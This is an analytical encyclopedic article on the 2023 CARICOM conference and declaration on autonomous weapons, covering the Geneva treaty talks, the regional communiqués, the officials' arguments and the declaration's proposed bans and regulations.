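# The 2023 CARICOM Conference and Declaration on Autonomous Weapons

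## Autonomous weapons talks and the Latin American and Caribbean call for a treaty, to mid-2023

On 5 and 6 September 2023, government representatives of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) met in Port of Spain, Trinidad and Tobago, to discuss the human impacts of autonomous weapons. They adopted a declaration supporting a treaty that would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the rest. By then, diplomats in Geneva had discussed the subject for nine years without opening negotiations. In February 2023, governments from across Latin America and the Caribbean had jointly called for a treaty at a conference in Costa Rica.

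CARICOM, founded in 1973, coordinates its 15 members' trade, foreign policy and security. Fourteen of them belong to the United Nations: Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Barbados, Belize, Dominica, Grenada, Guyana, Haiti, Jamaica, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Suriname, and Trinidad and Tobago. The fifteenth, Montserrat, is a British overseas territory and has no UN seat of its own.

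### What an autonomous weapon is

An autonomous weapons system, once someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them from sensor data, without further human intervention. States have never agreed on a definition, but the working definitions are similar. In *Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*, Docherty (2023), speaking for the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch, described systems that choose and engage targets "based on sensor processing rather than human inputs". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war, uses nearly the same definition.

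Turkish drones flew in Libya's civil war in 2020. According to The Tico Times' *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation*, this was the only use of autonomous weapons that the UN had documented by February 2023. A drone of this type can fly over an area, match its camera images against stored target types and dive at a match without an operator. However, the drones' reported "autonomy capacity" does not prove that they attacked anyone autonomously.

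With a remotely piloted drone, by contrast, a pilot who may be thousands of kilometres away watches the video, picks the target and gives the order to fire. The two aircraft can look identical. Orr (2023), in *Regulating autonomous weapons*, a speech she gave as the ICRC's regional director for the Americas, warned that a software update or a change in military doctrine could turn today's remote-controlled weapons into autonomous ones. Banning a particular kind of hardware would therefore not address the problem. This is one reason diplomats argue about "meaningful human control", which requires that a person understands, decides on and can limit a use of force. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, also distinguishes autonomous weapons from automatic systems, whose programmed action is wholly predictable.

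### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The CCW is a framework treaty. *Grenada Joins Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2014), from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), explains that the convention contains the rules for joining, while separate protocols regulate particular weapons. Its five protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other things. A treaty on autonomous weapons could become a sixth protocol.

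*Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) traces the talks to 2013, when Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, urged states to declare national moratoriums on "lethal autonomous robotics". At the suggestion of Brazil and France, the parties to the CCW then agreed to hold a meeting of experts, which they repeated yearly until 2016. In December 2016 they replaced these meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which was to explore options and agree on recommendations.

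The group's main product before 2023 was a list of 11 guiding principles, adopted in 2019. These affirmed that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons, and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. Amandeep Singh Gill of India, who had chaired the group, had sorted the proposals for what should follow into three kinds: a legally binding instrument, a political declaration or similar non-binding document, and a clarification of existing law. The group reached no consensus on which to pursue. Blanchard and Goussac find growing support for a two-tier structure, in which states would ban some autonomous weapons and set limits on the others. But either a treaty or a non-binding document could use that structure, so this support did not settle the choice between them.

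To open treaty negotiations, the CCW's parties must adopt a mandate by consensus, which in practice means that no party objects. This rule gave opponents of a treaty power out of proportion to their numbers. In *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, written for Just Security in March 2023, Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch name India, Russia and the United States as the states that had most consistently resisted a treaty. They report that a handful of military powers, above all Russia, had repeatedly blocked proposals to move to negotiations since 2021. Docherty and Wareham campaign for a treaty, but the ICRC, which is more careful about blaming governments, also spoke of nine years without progress.

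### The case against a new treaty

The states that resisted a treaty argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. In autumn 2023, a delegate from one of these states told the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament, that international humanitarian law "fully applies" to these weapons and does not need updating for them, according to the UN record of the debate. The delegate also said that autonomous weapons have technological advantages and reduce the risks that come from the human factor, and that appeals to humanity and public conscience could not by themselves justify a ban.

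A milder position is that armed forces need guidance on the new technology, but that it should be voluntary. The United States took this position on 16 February 2023, when it proposed a political declaration on the military use of artificial intelligence and autonomy, which the State Department described as a set of "non-legally binding guidelines" on best practice. A Spanish version from Panama's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Declaración política sobre uso responsable de inteligencia artificial y autonomía* (2024), says that military AI can and should be ethical and responsible and should increase international security. It also says that the use of military AI in armed conflict must respect the humanitarian law that states have already accepted, but a government that endorses the declaration can continue to develop autonomous weapons.

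Both camps have formally agreed since 2019 that existing law applies, but they disagree about whether it is enough. Humanitarian law requires an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians and to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive. These are judgements about a particular attack, which a person is expected to make. Spoljaric Egger (2023), in *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference*, asked how civilians or wounded soldiers could remain protected if the users of a weapon no longer control whom it will kill. If that worry is sound, a general duty to obey the law will not help much, because the commander who activates the weapon may not know enough to obey it. The opposing delegation's answer, that machines avoid human failings, concerns how accurate the weapons might be and does little to settle who made the judgement.

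Just Security lists India, Russia and the United States among ten countries that were investing heavily in military AI and autonomous weapons. This investment does not refute their legal argument, but it helps to explain why they preferred guidelines to rules. It also supports the sceptics' best practical objection, which advocates of a treaty seldom discuss at length. A treaty does not bind states that stay out of it, and these are the states whose weapons matter most.

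### Caribbean states inside and outside the convention

Most CARICOM members had no formal part in the Geneva process. Only four were parties to the CCW in 2023, according to the accession dates in the UN Treaty Collection's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*. A July report in CaribMagPlus (2023) gives the same number. Trinidad and Tobago, the host of the September conference, acceded only on 29 July 2024. The other nine still had not joined in March 2025, when UNODA updated its list, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*.

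| CARICOM member of the UN | Party to the CCW in 2023 | At the San José conference, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Antigua and Barbuda | Yes, since August 2010 | Yes |
| Bahamas | No | Yes |
| Barbados | No | Yes |
| Belize | No | Yes |
| Dominica | No | No |
| Grenada | Yes, since December 2014 | No |
| Guyana | No | Yes |
| Haiti | No | Yes |
| Jamaica | Yes, since September 2008 | Yes |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | No | No |
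| Saint Lucia | No | Yes |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | Yes, since December 2010 | Yes |
| Suriname | No | Yes |
| Trinidad and Tobago | No | Yes |

The other ten could have attended the expert group, which admits states that are not parties, as Blanchard and Goussac note. But they could not take part in the decision, because only parties can give or withhold the consensus on which a negotiating mandate depends. A sixth protocol would not have bound the ten unless they also joined the convention.

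Membership would have made only a limited difference, however, because the consensus rule lets any party stop a negotiation. Jamaica's support for a mandate could not outweigh a Russian objection. In the General Assembly, CARICOM has 14 of the 193 votes and no government has a veto. Discussion there had already begun. In October 2022 Austria, speaking for 70 states in the First Committee, called for more intensive work on autonomous weapons and mentioned "internationally agreed rules and limits".

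### The San José conference and the Belén Communiqué

The government of Costa Rica and FUNPADEM, a Costa Rican peace foundation, held the first regional intergovernmental conference on autonomous weapons on 23 and 24 February 2023. The announcement in Project Ploughshares' *Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) shows that the delegates met in Belén de Heredia, outside the capital, although the event is usually called the San José conference. Its outcome, the Belén Communiqué, is named after the town.

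Twenty-nine Latin American and Caribbean states took part, according to *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward*, a campaign group's press release published by Scoop. Eleven of them belong to CARICOM, and eight of those eleven were not parties to the CCW. Thirteen countries from other regions sent observers: Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Russia, Switzerland and the United States. The observers included two of the three leading opponents of a treaty.

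Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the delegates in a recorded video that nine years of attempts to create a regulatory framework had failed. Spoljaric Egger asked them to agree on a strong regional commitment to a treaty, which in the ICRC's view should ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. She reminded them that countries of the region had worked for the treaty banning nuclear weapons and for the Arms Trade Treaty. They had also helped to prevent weaker standards in the CCW from undermining the ban on cluster munitions, which states had negotiated outside the CCW.

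In the communiqué, the states recognise that emerging technologies raise new questions about the role of humans in warfare, and they call it "paramount to maintain meaningful human control". They invoke humanitarian law, human rights law, the UN Charter and the Martens Clause, under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people even where no specific rule does. They also call for states to develop and strengthen existing law. Their central commitment is to work together for the "urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument, with prohibitions and regulations" on autonomy in weapons systems.

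The states promised diplomatic effort, but none undertook to sign a particular treaty or give up a particular weapon, and the phrase "prohibitions and regulations" leaves negotiators to decide which weapons to prohibit and which to regulate. The states also did not choose a forum, and referred to work in the CCW and in "other multilateral fora". Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023) praised a decision to work in forums beyond the CCW, which is somewhat stronger than what the governments had agreed. *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023), by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, describes the communiqué more accurately, as setting no roadmap but making political work outside the CCW normal and bringing in Caribbean states that the Geneva talks had left out.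 Some governments at the conference, including Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago, were ready to go further and welcomed the possibility of action in places such as the UN General Assembly or the Human Rights Council.

The number of endorsers is uncertain. Campaigners and newspapers counted 33 states, four more than Scoop lists as participants. Latin America and the Caribbean have 33 sovereign states, so if that count is right, every one of them endorsed the text, including the four missing from the list: Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. All 14 CARICOM members of the UN would also have endorsed a treaty six months before they met in Port of Spain. Just Security more cautiously refers to "over 30 States" and "nearly every country" in the region.

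The expert group met again in Geneva ten days later, from 6 to 10 March. *States make progress on policy at UN discussions* (2023), by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reports five additional written proposals for an international framework and more focused discussion than before. The consensus rule still applied to all the proposals.

### Other regional texts of 2023

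A month after the San José conference, the Ibero-American heads of state and government met in Santo Domingo. Their group includes Spain, Portugal, Andorra and the Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries of Latin America, but no CARICOM members. On 25 March 2023 they issued a special communiqué, SEGIB's *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* (2023), which they expressly presented as an echo of the Belén communiqué. SEGIB is the summit's secretariat. The leaders undertook to promote negotiation of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, to seek common positions, to cooperate with international organisations, civil society and academics, and to continue discussions with a view to recommendations for the CCW and other forums. They no longer described the negotiation as "urgent", but the call now had the backing of presidents and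 prime ministers, and three European states had joined it.

Orr named three further texts when she spoke in Port of Spain that September: a communiqué of the Central American Integration System (SICA), a resolution of the Central American Parliament (PARLACEN) and a resolution of the General Assembly of the Organization of American States (OAS). She dated all three to 2023 and cited them as proof of the region's commitment, but she gave no exact dates and quoted no wording. Her list is good evidence that the subject had spread from one conference to the region's standing institutions, but it does not show that each of them called for a treaty in terms as strong as those used at Belén.

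The three bodies also differ in their reach into the Caribbean. *Protection of Persons in Case of Disasters* (López, 2023), a speech on behalf of SICA's member states, names all eight. Belize is the only one that also belongs to CARICOM. PARLACEN is a Central American assembly whose resolutions do not bind governments. The OAS, whose General Assembly held its regular session in June 2023, is much broader and includes all 14 of CARICOM's UN members. It also includes the United States, and a text that Washington could accept was unlikely to press as hard for a treaty as one written without US involvement. CARICOM had yet to adopt its own text.

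## The Port of Spain conference, July to September 2023

### The July workshop on joining the CCW

On 11 and 12 July 2023, two months before the conference, CARICOM officials met at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Port of Spain for a workshop intended to persuade more Caribbean states to join the CCW. CARICOM's Implementation Agency for Crime and Security (IMPACS) hosted it with UNODA, and the European Union sponsored it (Carib Mag Plus, 2023).

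Lieutenant Colonel Michael Jones, the executive director of IMPACS, told the workshop that the region had barely taken part in the Geneva talks. According to Trinidad and Tobago Newsday's *Caricom to discuss risks of lethal autonomous weapons*, he said that since 2014 only one Caribbean party to the convention, and apparently one Caribbean observer state, had attended a CCW meeting on autonomous weapons. Non-members could have attended as observers, so the membership rules only partly explain the absence, and joining the convention would not guarantee attendance. Jones also asked governments to attend CCW meetings and said the region needed to know more about AI technologies.

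Reginald Armour, the attorney general of Trinidad and Tobago, gave the main speech. He said that the region was not immune to the risks of autonomous weapons, and that balancing the benefits of technology against human rights and international law would be an "intricate challenge". He was blunter with reporters afterwards, calling the weapons "a clear and present danger" and saying that governments that waited to react would never catch up. But he also treated the problem as a future one, and wanted laws ready for "if and when" it emerged.

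Armour also planned to recommend to Cabinet that Trinidad and Tobago regulate autonomous weapons by law. If Cabinet agreed, the Law Reform Commission would develop a policy, and legislation would follow from it. *Armour takes recommendations on ‘killer robots’ to Cabinet* (Ramdeo, 2023) quotes him as saying that Cabinet "may or may not accept" the recommendations.

The September declaration also originated in this workshop. According to Ramdeo, the workshop's outcomes included an effort to develop a common CARICOM position and a recommendation that the Conference of Heads of Government, CARICOM's highest body, adopt a declaration. Government representatives, rather than the heads of government, adopted one in September.

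In its report on the first day of the September conference, the Trinidad Guardian incorrectly dated the Latin American and Caribbean conference on autonomous weapons to July. That conference took place in Costa Rica in February, as Just Security reported at the time and the Antiguan diplomat Sir Ronald Sanders (2023) noted in a June newspaper column. The July meeting was the CCW workshop, a smaller event with a different purpose.

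### Why a crime agency was the host

Arms policy in the Caribbean is largely about gangs, which helps explain why a crime and security agency hosted a conference on weapons that diplomats in Geneva discuss as weapons of war. A study by IMPACS and the Small Arms Survey, a research institute in Geneva, put the rate of violent deaths in CARICOM states at almost three times the global average. More than half of all Caribbean homicides involved firearms, and in some countries 90 per cent did, according to Carib Mag Plus' *Death rate in CARICOM three times global average* (2023). The regional share rose to 86 per cent in 2023–24, partly because conditions in Haiti had deteriorated, according to Small Arms Survey (2025).

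CARICOM's heads of government had met in Port of Spain on 17 and 18 April 2023 for a symposium on crime and issued two declarations. One, printed in Searchlight's *Declaration by CARICOM Heads of Government* (2023), treats violence as a public health issue and describes illegal guns and organised gangs as a threat to democracy. According to GLEPHA, a policing and public health association, the leaders agreed in this declaration to ban assault weapons in the region, except for security forces and sporting competitions, and to support Mexico's legal action against American gun manufacturers.

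The other declaration is much shorter. In SKNIS's *Declaration by Heads of Government War on Guns* (2023), the leaders call on the United States to stop the illegal export of firearms and ammunition to the Caribbean, and lament that crime consumes a disproportionate share of their budgets. They do not mention autonomous weapons, but CARICOM officials made much the same complaint about those weapons in September, saying that foreign manufacturers' weapons end up with Caribbean criminals and Caribbean governments bear the cost.

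IMPACS already handled much of CARICOM's diplomacy on weapons. Callixtus Joseph, its coordinator for regional crime and security strategy, delivered CARICOM's statement in UN talks on ammunition and blamed gang violence and terrorism on the diversion of ammunition from lawful holders to unauthorised ones. The agency is also joint custodian of the Caribbean Firearms Roadmap, a regional plan against armed violence, with UNLIREC, the UN's regional disarmament centre, according to the centre's *Caribbean States Gather in Saint Lucia for 3rd Annual Meeting*. Joseph helped present the declaration on autonomous weapons in September.

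CARICOM (2023) said after the conference that war and humanitarian law had dominated the global discussion, and that the Caribbean could contribute its experience of weapons reaching criminals. This is a fair point, but the treaty CARICOM wanted would bind states, so a ban on using certain weapons in war would not stop a gang from using one. It would help the Caribbean mainly by leaving fewer of them to steal or sell. For more direct protection, negotiators would also have to write rules on production and transfer, or governments would have to rely on their own criminal law.

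### The organisers

Four bodies organised the September conference. IMPACS hosted it with support from Armour's Office of the Attorney General and Ministry of Legal Affairs, on behalf of the government of Trinidad and Tobago. Their partners were Soka Gakkai International (SGI), a Buddhist organisation that works for peace, culture and education, and Stop Killer Robots, the pro-treaty coalition. SGI is a member of that coalition, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023).

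Two of the four organisers were therefore advocates of the treaty that the delegates had come to discuss, and both spoke at the conference. On the second day Hayato Yamashita, an SGI programme coordinator, read a statement calling for treaty negotiations to start urgently (Soka Gakkai International, *SGI Joins CARICOM Conference on Autonomous Weapons*, 2023). No speaker on record argued, as opponents of a treaty do, that existing law was enough. The agreement reached in Port of Spain is thus weak evidence that a treaty is a good idea, but better evidence of what Caribbean governments wanted, since most of them had already backed a treaty in the Belén Communiqué.

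The same interests affect what the public knows of the meeting. CARICOM, Stop Killer Robots and SGI all published accounts of their own event. The fullest press report of the national statements is *Caribbean Moving Against "Killer Robots"* (Richards, 2023), published by the news agency InDepthNews. A note under the article discloses that it was part of a joint media project between the agency's publisher and SGI. There is no sign that Richards misquoted anyone, but his article is the main record of the statements by Barbados and Belize, and he mixes them, without saying so, with remarks that Armour and others had made at the July workshop.

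Work on the declaration began before the delegates arrived. Stop Killer Robots mentions "a series of consultations", and Belize told the meeting that it was ready to support "the declaration", which suggests that delegates already expected one. Craig Ramlal, an engineer who heads an AI centre at the University of the West Indies, worked on it with IMPACS, according to the university's *Spotlight Speakers*. The Trinidad Guardian described a more ambitious aim, which was to propose a "zero-draft policy", a rough first text for negotiators to work from, to the international community.

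### Who took part

Published accounts of the conference describe most participants by kind and name few of them.

| Kind of participant | Named on record |
|---|---|
| CARICOM governments | Barbados, Belize, Grenada, Trinidad and Tobago |
| CARICOM members' missions to the UN | Che A. Phillip, Grenada's permanent representative |
| Regional bodies | Caribbean Court of Justice, CARICOM Secretariat, IMPACS, Caribbean Public Health Agency (CARPHA), Regional Security System |
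| States outside CARICOM | Costa Rica |
| International organisations | International Committee of the Red Cross; UN agencies also attended |
| Campaigners | Soka Gakkai International, Stop Killer Robots |

Academics, technical experts and members of the diplomatic corps also attended. The list of governments is certainly incomplete, because CARICOM refers to its members' representatives collectively. Sanders also spoke, but this does not prove that Antigua and Barbuda sent a delegation, because he was its ambassador to the United States and the OAS and published his speech as his own opinion.

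The regional bodies on the list fit the host's interests. The Regional Security System is a defence and policing arrangement among eastern Caribbean states, and CARPHA's presence is consistent with the April symposium, where the leaders had treated violence as a public health issue. On the second day, Hayley Ramsay-Jones, who directed SGI's Geneva liaison office, spoke at a session on "intersectional perspectives", which covered how race, gender, class and other grounds of discrimination combine. The delegates adopted the declaration the same day.

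### What the officials argued

Armour repeated an example he had used in July. A soldier is aiming a gun across a street when a child runs into the line of fire, and he pauses because he sees that he is about to harm an innocent civilian. Armour told the Trinidad Guardian that with an algorithm in charge "there is no pause", and that civilians would become major casualties.

This is too strong as a claim about engineering, because a designer can program a weapon to hold fire when its sensors detect another person. But the software must recognise the child, perhaps in bad light or half hidden by a car, and its designers must have anticipated the situation, whereas a soldier can respond to something nobody foresaw. Armour's argument therefore depends on how reliable the machines are. If they came to recognise civilians better than frightened soldiers do, his example would count for less, and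 the states that resist a treaty expect something of this kind. SGI's representatives raised an objection that does not depend on accuracy, holding that people should never delegate decisions over life and death to machines.

Fitzgerald Hinds, the minister of national security, spoke of the "inherent danger" of autonomous weapons in the wrong hands, according to TTT's *Human Impacts Of Autonomous Weapons In The Region*. He also spoke to the press about 3D-printed "ghost" firearms, which police in Trinidad and Tobago had found on 30 August, a week before the conference. Hinds concluded that weapons technology keeps changing and that crime-fighting has to change with it. In July, Jones had drawn a similar parallel with privately made firearms.

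Printed guns are not autonomous. The discovery shows that Caribbean criminals take up new technology when it suits them, but not how soon they would take up autonomous weapons. Small Arms Survey (2024) describes privately made firearms in the region that are assembled from partly finished and factory-made components, a fairly simple job. An editorial published during the conference, Trinidad and Tobago Newsday's *Curbing killer machines*, reported that printed guns were thought to be a small share of the region's illicit firearms, though nobody knew the true number because they carry no serial numbers. The editorial also expressed doubt that new laws would have much effect, because they would be hard to enforce, but recommended that a parliamentary committee study both problems.

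Barbados was more guarded than the host government. Its representatives acknowledged that autonomous weapons could bring "significant military advantage", but weighed this against the possible loss of human control over critical decisions in war. Belize went further towards a ban. According to Richards, it encouraged all CARICOM members to join discussions that could open negotiations on a treaty prohibiting the weapons. Trinidad and Tobago's statement supported binding rules "to prohibit and regulate" them, which would leave some of the weapons legal. The difference matters to negotiators, but it did not prevent agreement in Port of Spain.

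Maritza Chan Valverde, Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN, spoke at the opening along with Armour, Hinds and Jones. Her appearance linked the Caribbean initiative to the wider Latin American one. According to CARICOM, all four speakers supported a new legally binding instrument. Jones asked for "a united voice" from the region and said that autonomous weapons would affect how governments police communities and secure borders, as well as how they fight wars.

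### Sanders and the case for national bans

Most speakers looked to a treaty, but Sanders wanted Caribbean governments to act before there was one. He had argued this in his June column, predicting that a treaty would take years and probably ignore the circumstances of small states. He had also complained that too few senior politicians had attended the Costa Rica conference, so lawmakers still knew little of the danger. In his speech of 5 September he pointed out that the expert group's session in May had ended without substantive progress, although in July the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called for a treaty by 2026.

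Sanders, in *The Caribbean should ban lethal autonomous weapons*, a shortened version of the speech, makes four recommendations:

1. Caribbean states should pass laws that strictly ban the import of autonomous weapons.
2. Anyone who breaks these laws should face severe penalties, from heavy fines to long prison sentences.
3. The use of such a weapon should carry still heavier penalties, potentially the maximum term.
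4. Every Caribbean leader at the coming UN General Assembly should call for a legally binding instrument.

He said the matter was urgent because autonomous weapons "pose a clear and present danger to the Caribbean". He described a drone with facial recognition that finds its target, kills and escapes unnoticed. He named judges, police officers and political leaders as possible victims, and power stations, ports and water supplies as possible targets. On the same day, Armour told reporters that there were no current reports of such weapons in Trinidad and Tobago, and he declined to predict when they might reach the Caribbean.

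Armour's statement covers only one country, and a lack of reports does not prove a lack of weapons, especially if the killer drone works undetected. But Sanders offered no Caribbean case either. He cited the region's illegal guns and the fighting in Ukraine, and otherwise asked the audience to imagine what criminals might do. He also asked how long it would be before the weapons reached the wrong hands, which implies that they had not yet done so. "Present" was therefore the wrong word for the danger, although it was plausible and the technology for it existed.

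This does not undermine his proposals, because the best time to ban a weapon is before anyone in the country owns one. A more practical problem is that the import ban would be hard to enforce. Sanders himself called policing the region's vast sea borders against small, high-tech weapons a daunting task. Orr's warning about software updates also means that a drone could be legal when customs inspects it and become illegal after delivery, so a ban would have to cover converting drones as well as importing them. The heavier penalties for use might add little, because killing someone with a drone is already murder.

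The fourth recommendation was only for a few sentences in each leader's speech. Stop Killer Robots wanted more from the Caribbean governments that autumn, urging them also to raise the subject in the First Committee and to co-sponsor and vote for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons.

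## What the declaration says

The organisers posted the CARICOM Declaration on Autonomous Weapons Systems on the conference website. In September 2023, CARICOM, Stop Killer Robots and Richards quoted long passages from it. The account below relies on those passages rather than the complete document, which may contain further points.

### The two prohibitions

In the central passage, the states undertake to work towards a treaty on autonomous weapons. The treaty would ban "unpredictable or uncontrollable" weapons that can use force without meaningful human control, ban weapons "designed or employed to apply force against persons", and regulate all other autonomous weapons.

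Both bans closely follow what the ICRC had proposed. Orr set out its position to the delegates in Port of Spain, starting with weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A drone whose software keeps learning after launch could be one, since it might come to attack targets its operator never intended. Orr cited anti-personnel mines as an older example of weapons with uncontrollable effects, and noted that every CARICOM member state had ratified the treaty against them.

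She also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. Her ethical argument was that such weapons undermine the agency of the people using force and the dignity of the people they use it against. Her legal argument was that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not carry a significant risk of breaking humanitarian law. For example, a soldier becomes protected at the moment of surrendering or being badly wounded, and a machine may not detect the change.

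The word "employed" widens the ban to cover how a weapon is used, so a drone sold for destroying vehicles would still be banned if its user set it to target people. Tanks are a harder case because they have crews. The ICRC treats a tank as a military object, which an autonomous weapon could attack under strict conditions. The declaration's phrase "against persons" does not settle whether the ban covers such attacks, but the governments borrowed so much from the ICRC that they probably took the same view.

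The declaration's wording on human control is looser. Many autonomous weapons are "capable" of using force without meaningful human control, because control depends partly on how and where someone uses them, so the ban on uncontrollable weapons could cover nearly all of them. But the states also wanted regulations for "other forms of AWS", so they must have expected some autonomous weapons to remain legal. The narrower reading therefore fits the text better.

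The quoted passages do not define meaningful human control. At the Costa Rica conference in February, Docherty had suggested defining it by several components: whether the people in charge understand how the system works, whether the system is predictable and reliable, and whether those people have limited the time and area in which it operates. Negotiators could use such components to test a particular weapon, but they would still have to decide how much of each is enough.

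### Rules for the remaining weapons

The governments left the content of the regulations open. Orr set out the ICRC's more specific view that armed forces should use the remaining autonomous weapons only against clearly defined military objects, such as missiles, tanks or military aircraft, and only where no civilians are present. They should also limit the area, duration and scale of use, and a person should be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off.

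A naval gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles could meet these conditions on the open sea but might fail them in a harbour full of fishing boats. A treaty would therefore need rules on use as well as a list of banned weapons.

In August 2026, the ICRC and the UN were still asking for bans on unpredictable and anti-personnel autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

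### A common position and a request for help

The CARICOM states also agreed to maintain a unified stance "across all pertinent platforms" and to work with IMPACS to promote it. Much of the declaration's value to a small state comes from this shared position. A government with only a few diplomats in New York cannot follow every negotiation, but it can support a position its neighbours have already worked out.

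The states encouraged "engagement on AWS matters within the UN General Assembly and other inclusive multilateral forums". The word "inclusive" is pointed, since only four of their governments belonged to the CCW. But the states did not ask the General Assembly to open negotiations, and "engagement" could mean no more than speeches and resolutions. Docherty had gone further in February, urging governments to leave the CCW for another forum. She argued that willing states had produced strong disarmament treaties in 15 months or less, either on their own or through the General Assembly. The ICRC has been more willing to work through the CCW. Its *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* presents the CCW's November 2026 review conference as a chance to launch negotiations on a new protocol.

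According to Richards, the states also used the declaration to appeal to international organisations, development partners, companies and universities for money, training and technical help. They wanted to "meaningfully engage" in the talks and narrow the technological gap that might leave them more vulnerable. The request was practical, given how rarely Caribbean delegates had attended the Geneva meetings. The appeal to companies is more awkward, because some of the firms with the relevant expertise may also have an interest in weak rules. The quoted passage includes no sums or spending plan.

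The states also wanted negotiators to consider human and social factors, both in the treaty and in "subsequent national legislation". They evidently expected national laws to come after the treaty. Sanders had proposed at the same conference that national bans come first.

### Digital dehumanisation and discrimination

The declaration asks states to acknowledge the dangers of proliferation, unintended escalation and "digital dehumanisation". Campaigners use the last term to mean reducing people to data that machines then use to act against them. An autonomous weapon targets a person only because they match a stored target profile, which might be a heat signature, a weight or a face. Docherty quoted Heyns, the UN special rapporteur whose work had helped start the Geneva talks, as saying that the people targeted become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons".

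Part of this objection applies to other weapons too. A bomber crew may also know its target only as a set of coordinates, and killing someone with an artillery shell does not respect their dignity either. But in those cases a person has decided to attack that target, whereas with an autonomous weapon a calculation determines the final choice of target. People who think only the outcome matters will not find this difference decisive, but the CARICOM governments considered the objection at least serious enough to include in the declaration.

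The same passage deals with discrimination by race, ethnicity, nationality, class, religion, gender, age "or other status". Docherty described two ways this could happen. Someone could deliberately program a discriminatory profile, for instance by using skin colour or treating a beard as the sign of a man of military age. Or a profile could look neutral but reproduce the biases of its programmers and their society, as has happened with AI in other fields. Stop Killer Robots similarly warns that biased data would make anti-personnel systems harm already marginalised communities most.

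The states called for "an intersectional approach" to these risks, which considers several grounds of discrimination together. For example, a security system that never records race or income might still flag young men wearing certain clothing in a certain district after dark. If the police had mostly arrested poor young men there in the past, software trained on arrest records would learn to treat others like them as threats. A check for only racial bias or only age bias might miss the problem.

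### Gangs, police and the limits of the law of war

The most distinctively Caribbean passage concerns crime and policing. The states wanted a treaty that "takes into consideration" non-proliferation, the diversion of weapons to non-state actors, and the effects of autonomous weapons on domestic security, "including law enforcement and border security". As CARICOM and Richards quote the passage, the non-state actors include "non-state armed groups and terrorist groups", while Stop Killer Robots gives "criminals and terrorist groups". Neither list names gangs, but both lists are only examples, so gangs fit either one. CARICOM's press release repeatedly refers to gangs and criminals.

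The Geneva talks have centred on humanitarian law, but that law applies only in armed conflict. Suppose a factory in one country sells an army in another a batch of small drones that hunt people by facial recognition, much like the one Sanders described in Port of Spain. A corrupt officer sells one to a gang in Trinidad, the gang loads a judge's photograph, and the drone kills him.

Rules on the use of weapons in war would probably have no effect here. The ICRC's *How is the term “armed conflict” defined in international humanitarian law?* describes armed conflict as a factual state of hostilities, whether or not anyone has declared or recognised a war. Within a single country, The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Non-international armed conflict (NIAC)* distinguishes armed conflict from internal disturbances by how intense the fighting is and how organised the armed groups are. CARICOM's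 leaders had declared a "War on Guns" in April 2023, but that did not start a war in the legal sense, and the killing of the judge is murder under Trinidad and Tobago's criminal law. In Haiti, however, if the fighting amounts to an armed conflict, humanitarian law binds the gangs involved as well as the government, and killing a civilian judge could be a war crime.

A ban on producing and transferring anti-personnel autonomous weapons would help more. If both countries had joined a treaty with such a ban, the factory could not lawfully have built the drone. The quoted passages of the declaration do not show whether the governments wanted the bans to cover production and transfer as well as use. This is a large gap for a region that makes few weapons and suffers from stolen ones.

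The text under discussion in Geneva would have helped only in part. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, would have states refrain from manufacturing, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that "cannot be used in compliance with IHL" (international humanitarian law). It recommended restricting use to military objects but did not ban targeting people outright. A manufacturer could therefore keep selling the facial-recognition drone by arguing that an army might lawfully use it against enemy soldiers. The draft also did not cover policing or the diversion of weapons to gangs. The expert group agreed its final elements on 4 September 2026, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026).

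Under the draft, states were to ensure that they could deactivate the weapons in time, or build in mechanisms for self-destruction or self-deactivation. This safeguard was meant to limit harm on the battlefield, but it could still have been useful in Trinidad. An army might be able to use such a mechanism to disable a stolen drone, provided the gang had not already removed the mechanism.

Existing arms trade agreements address diversion more directly. Wallace (2023), in *First Committee General Debate*, a speech for CARICOM, said that a strong and universal Arms Trade Treaty could eliminate the diversion of weapons. That is optimistic, because an exporter can refuse a risky customer more easily than it can guard that customer's stockpiles for 20 years. But the treaty does address diversion by corrupt officers, which a ban on use does not.

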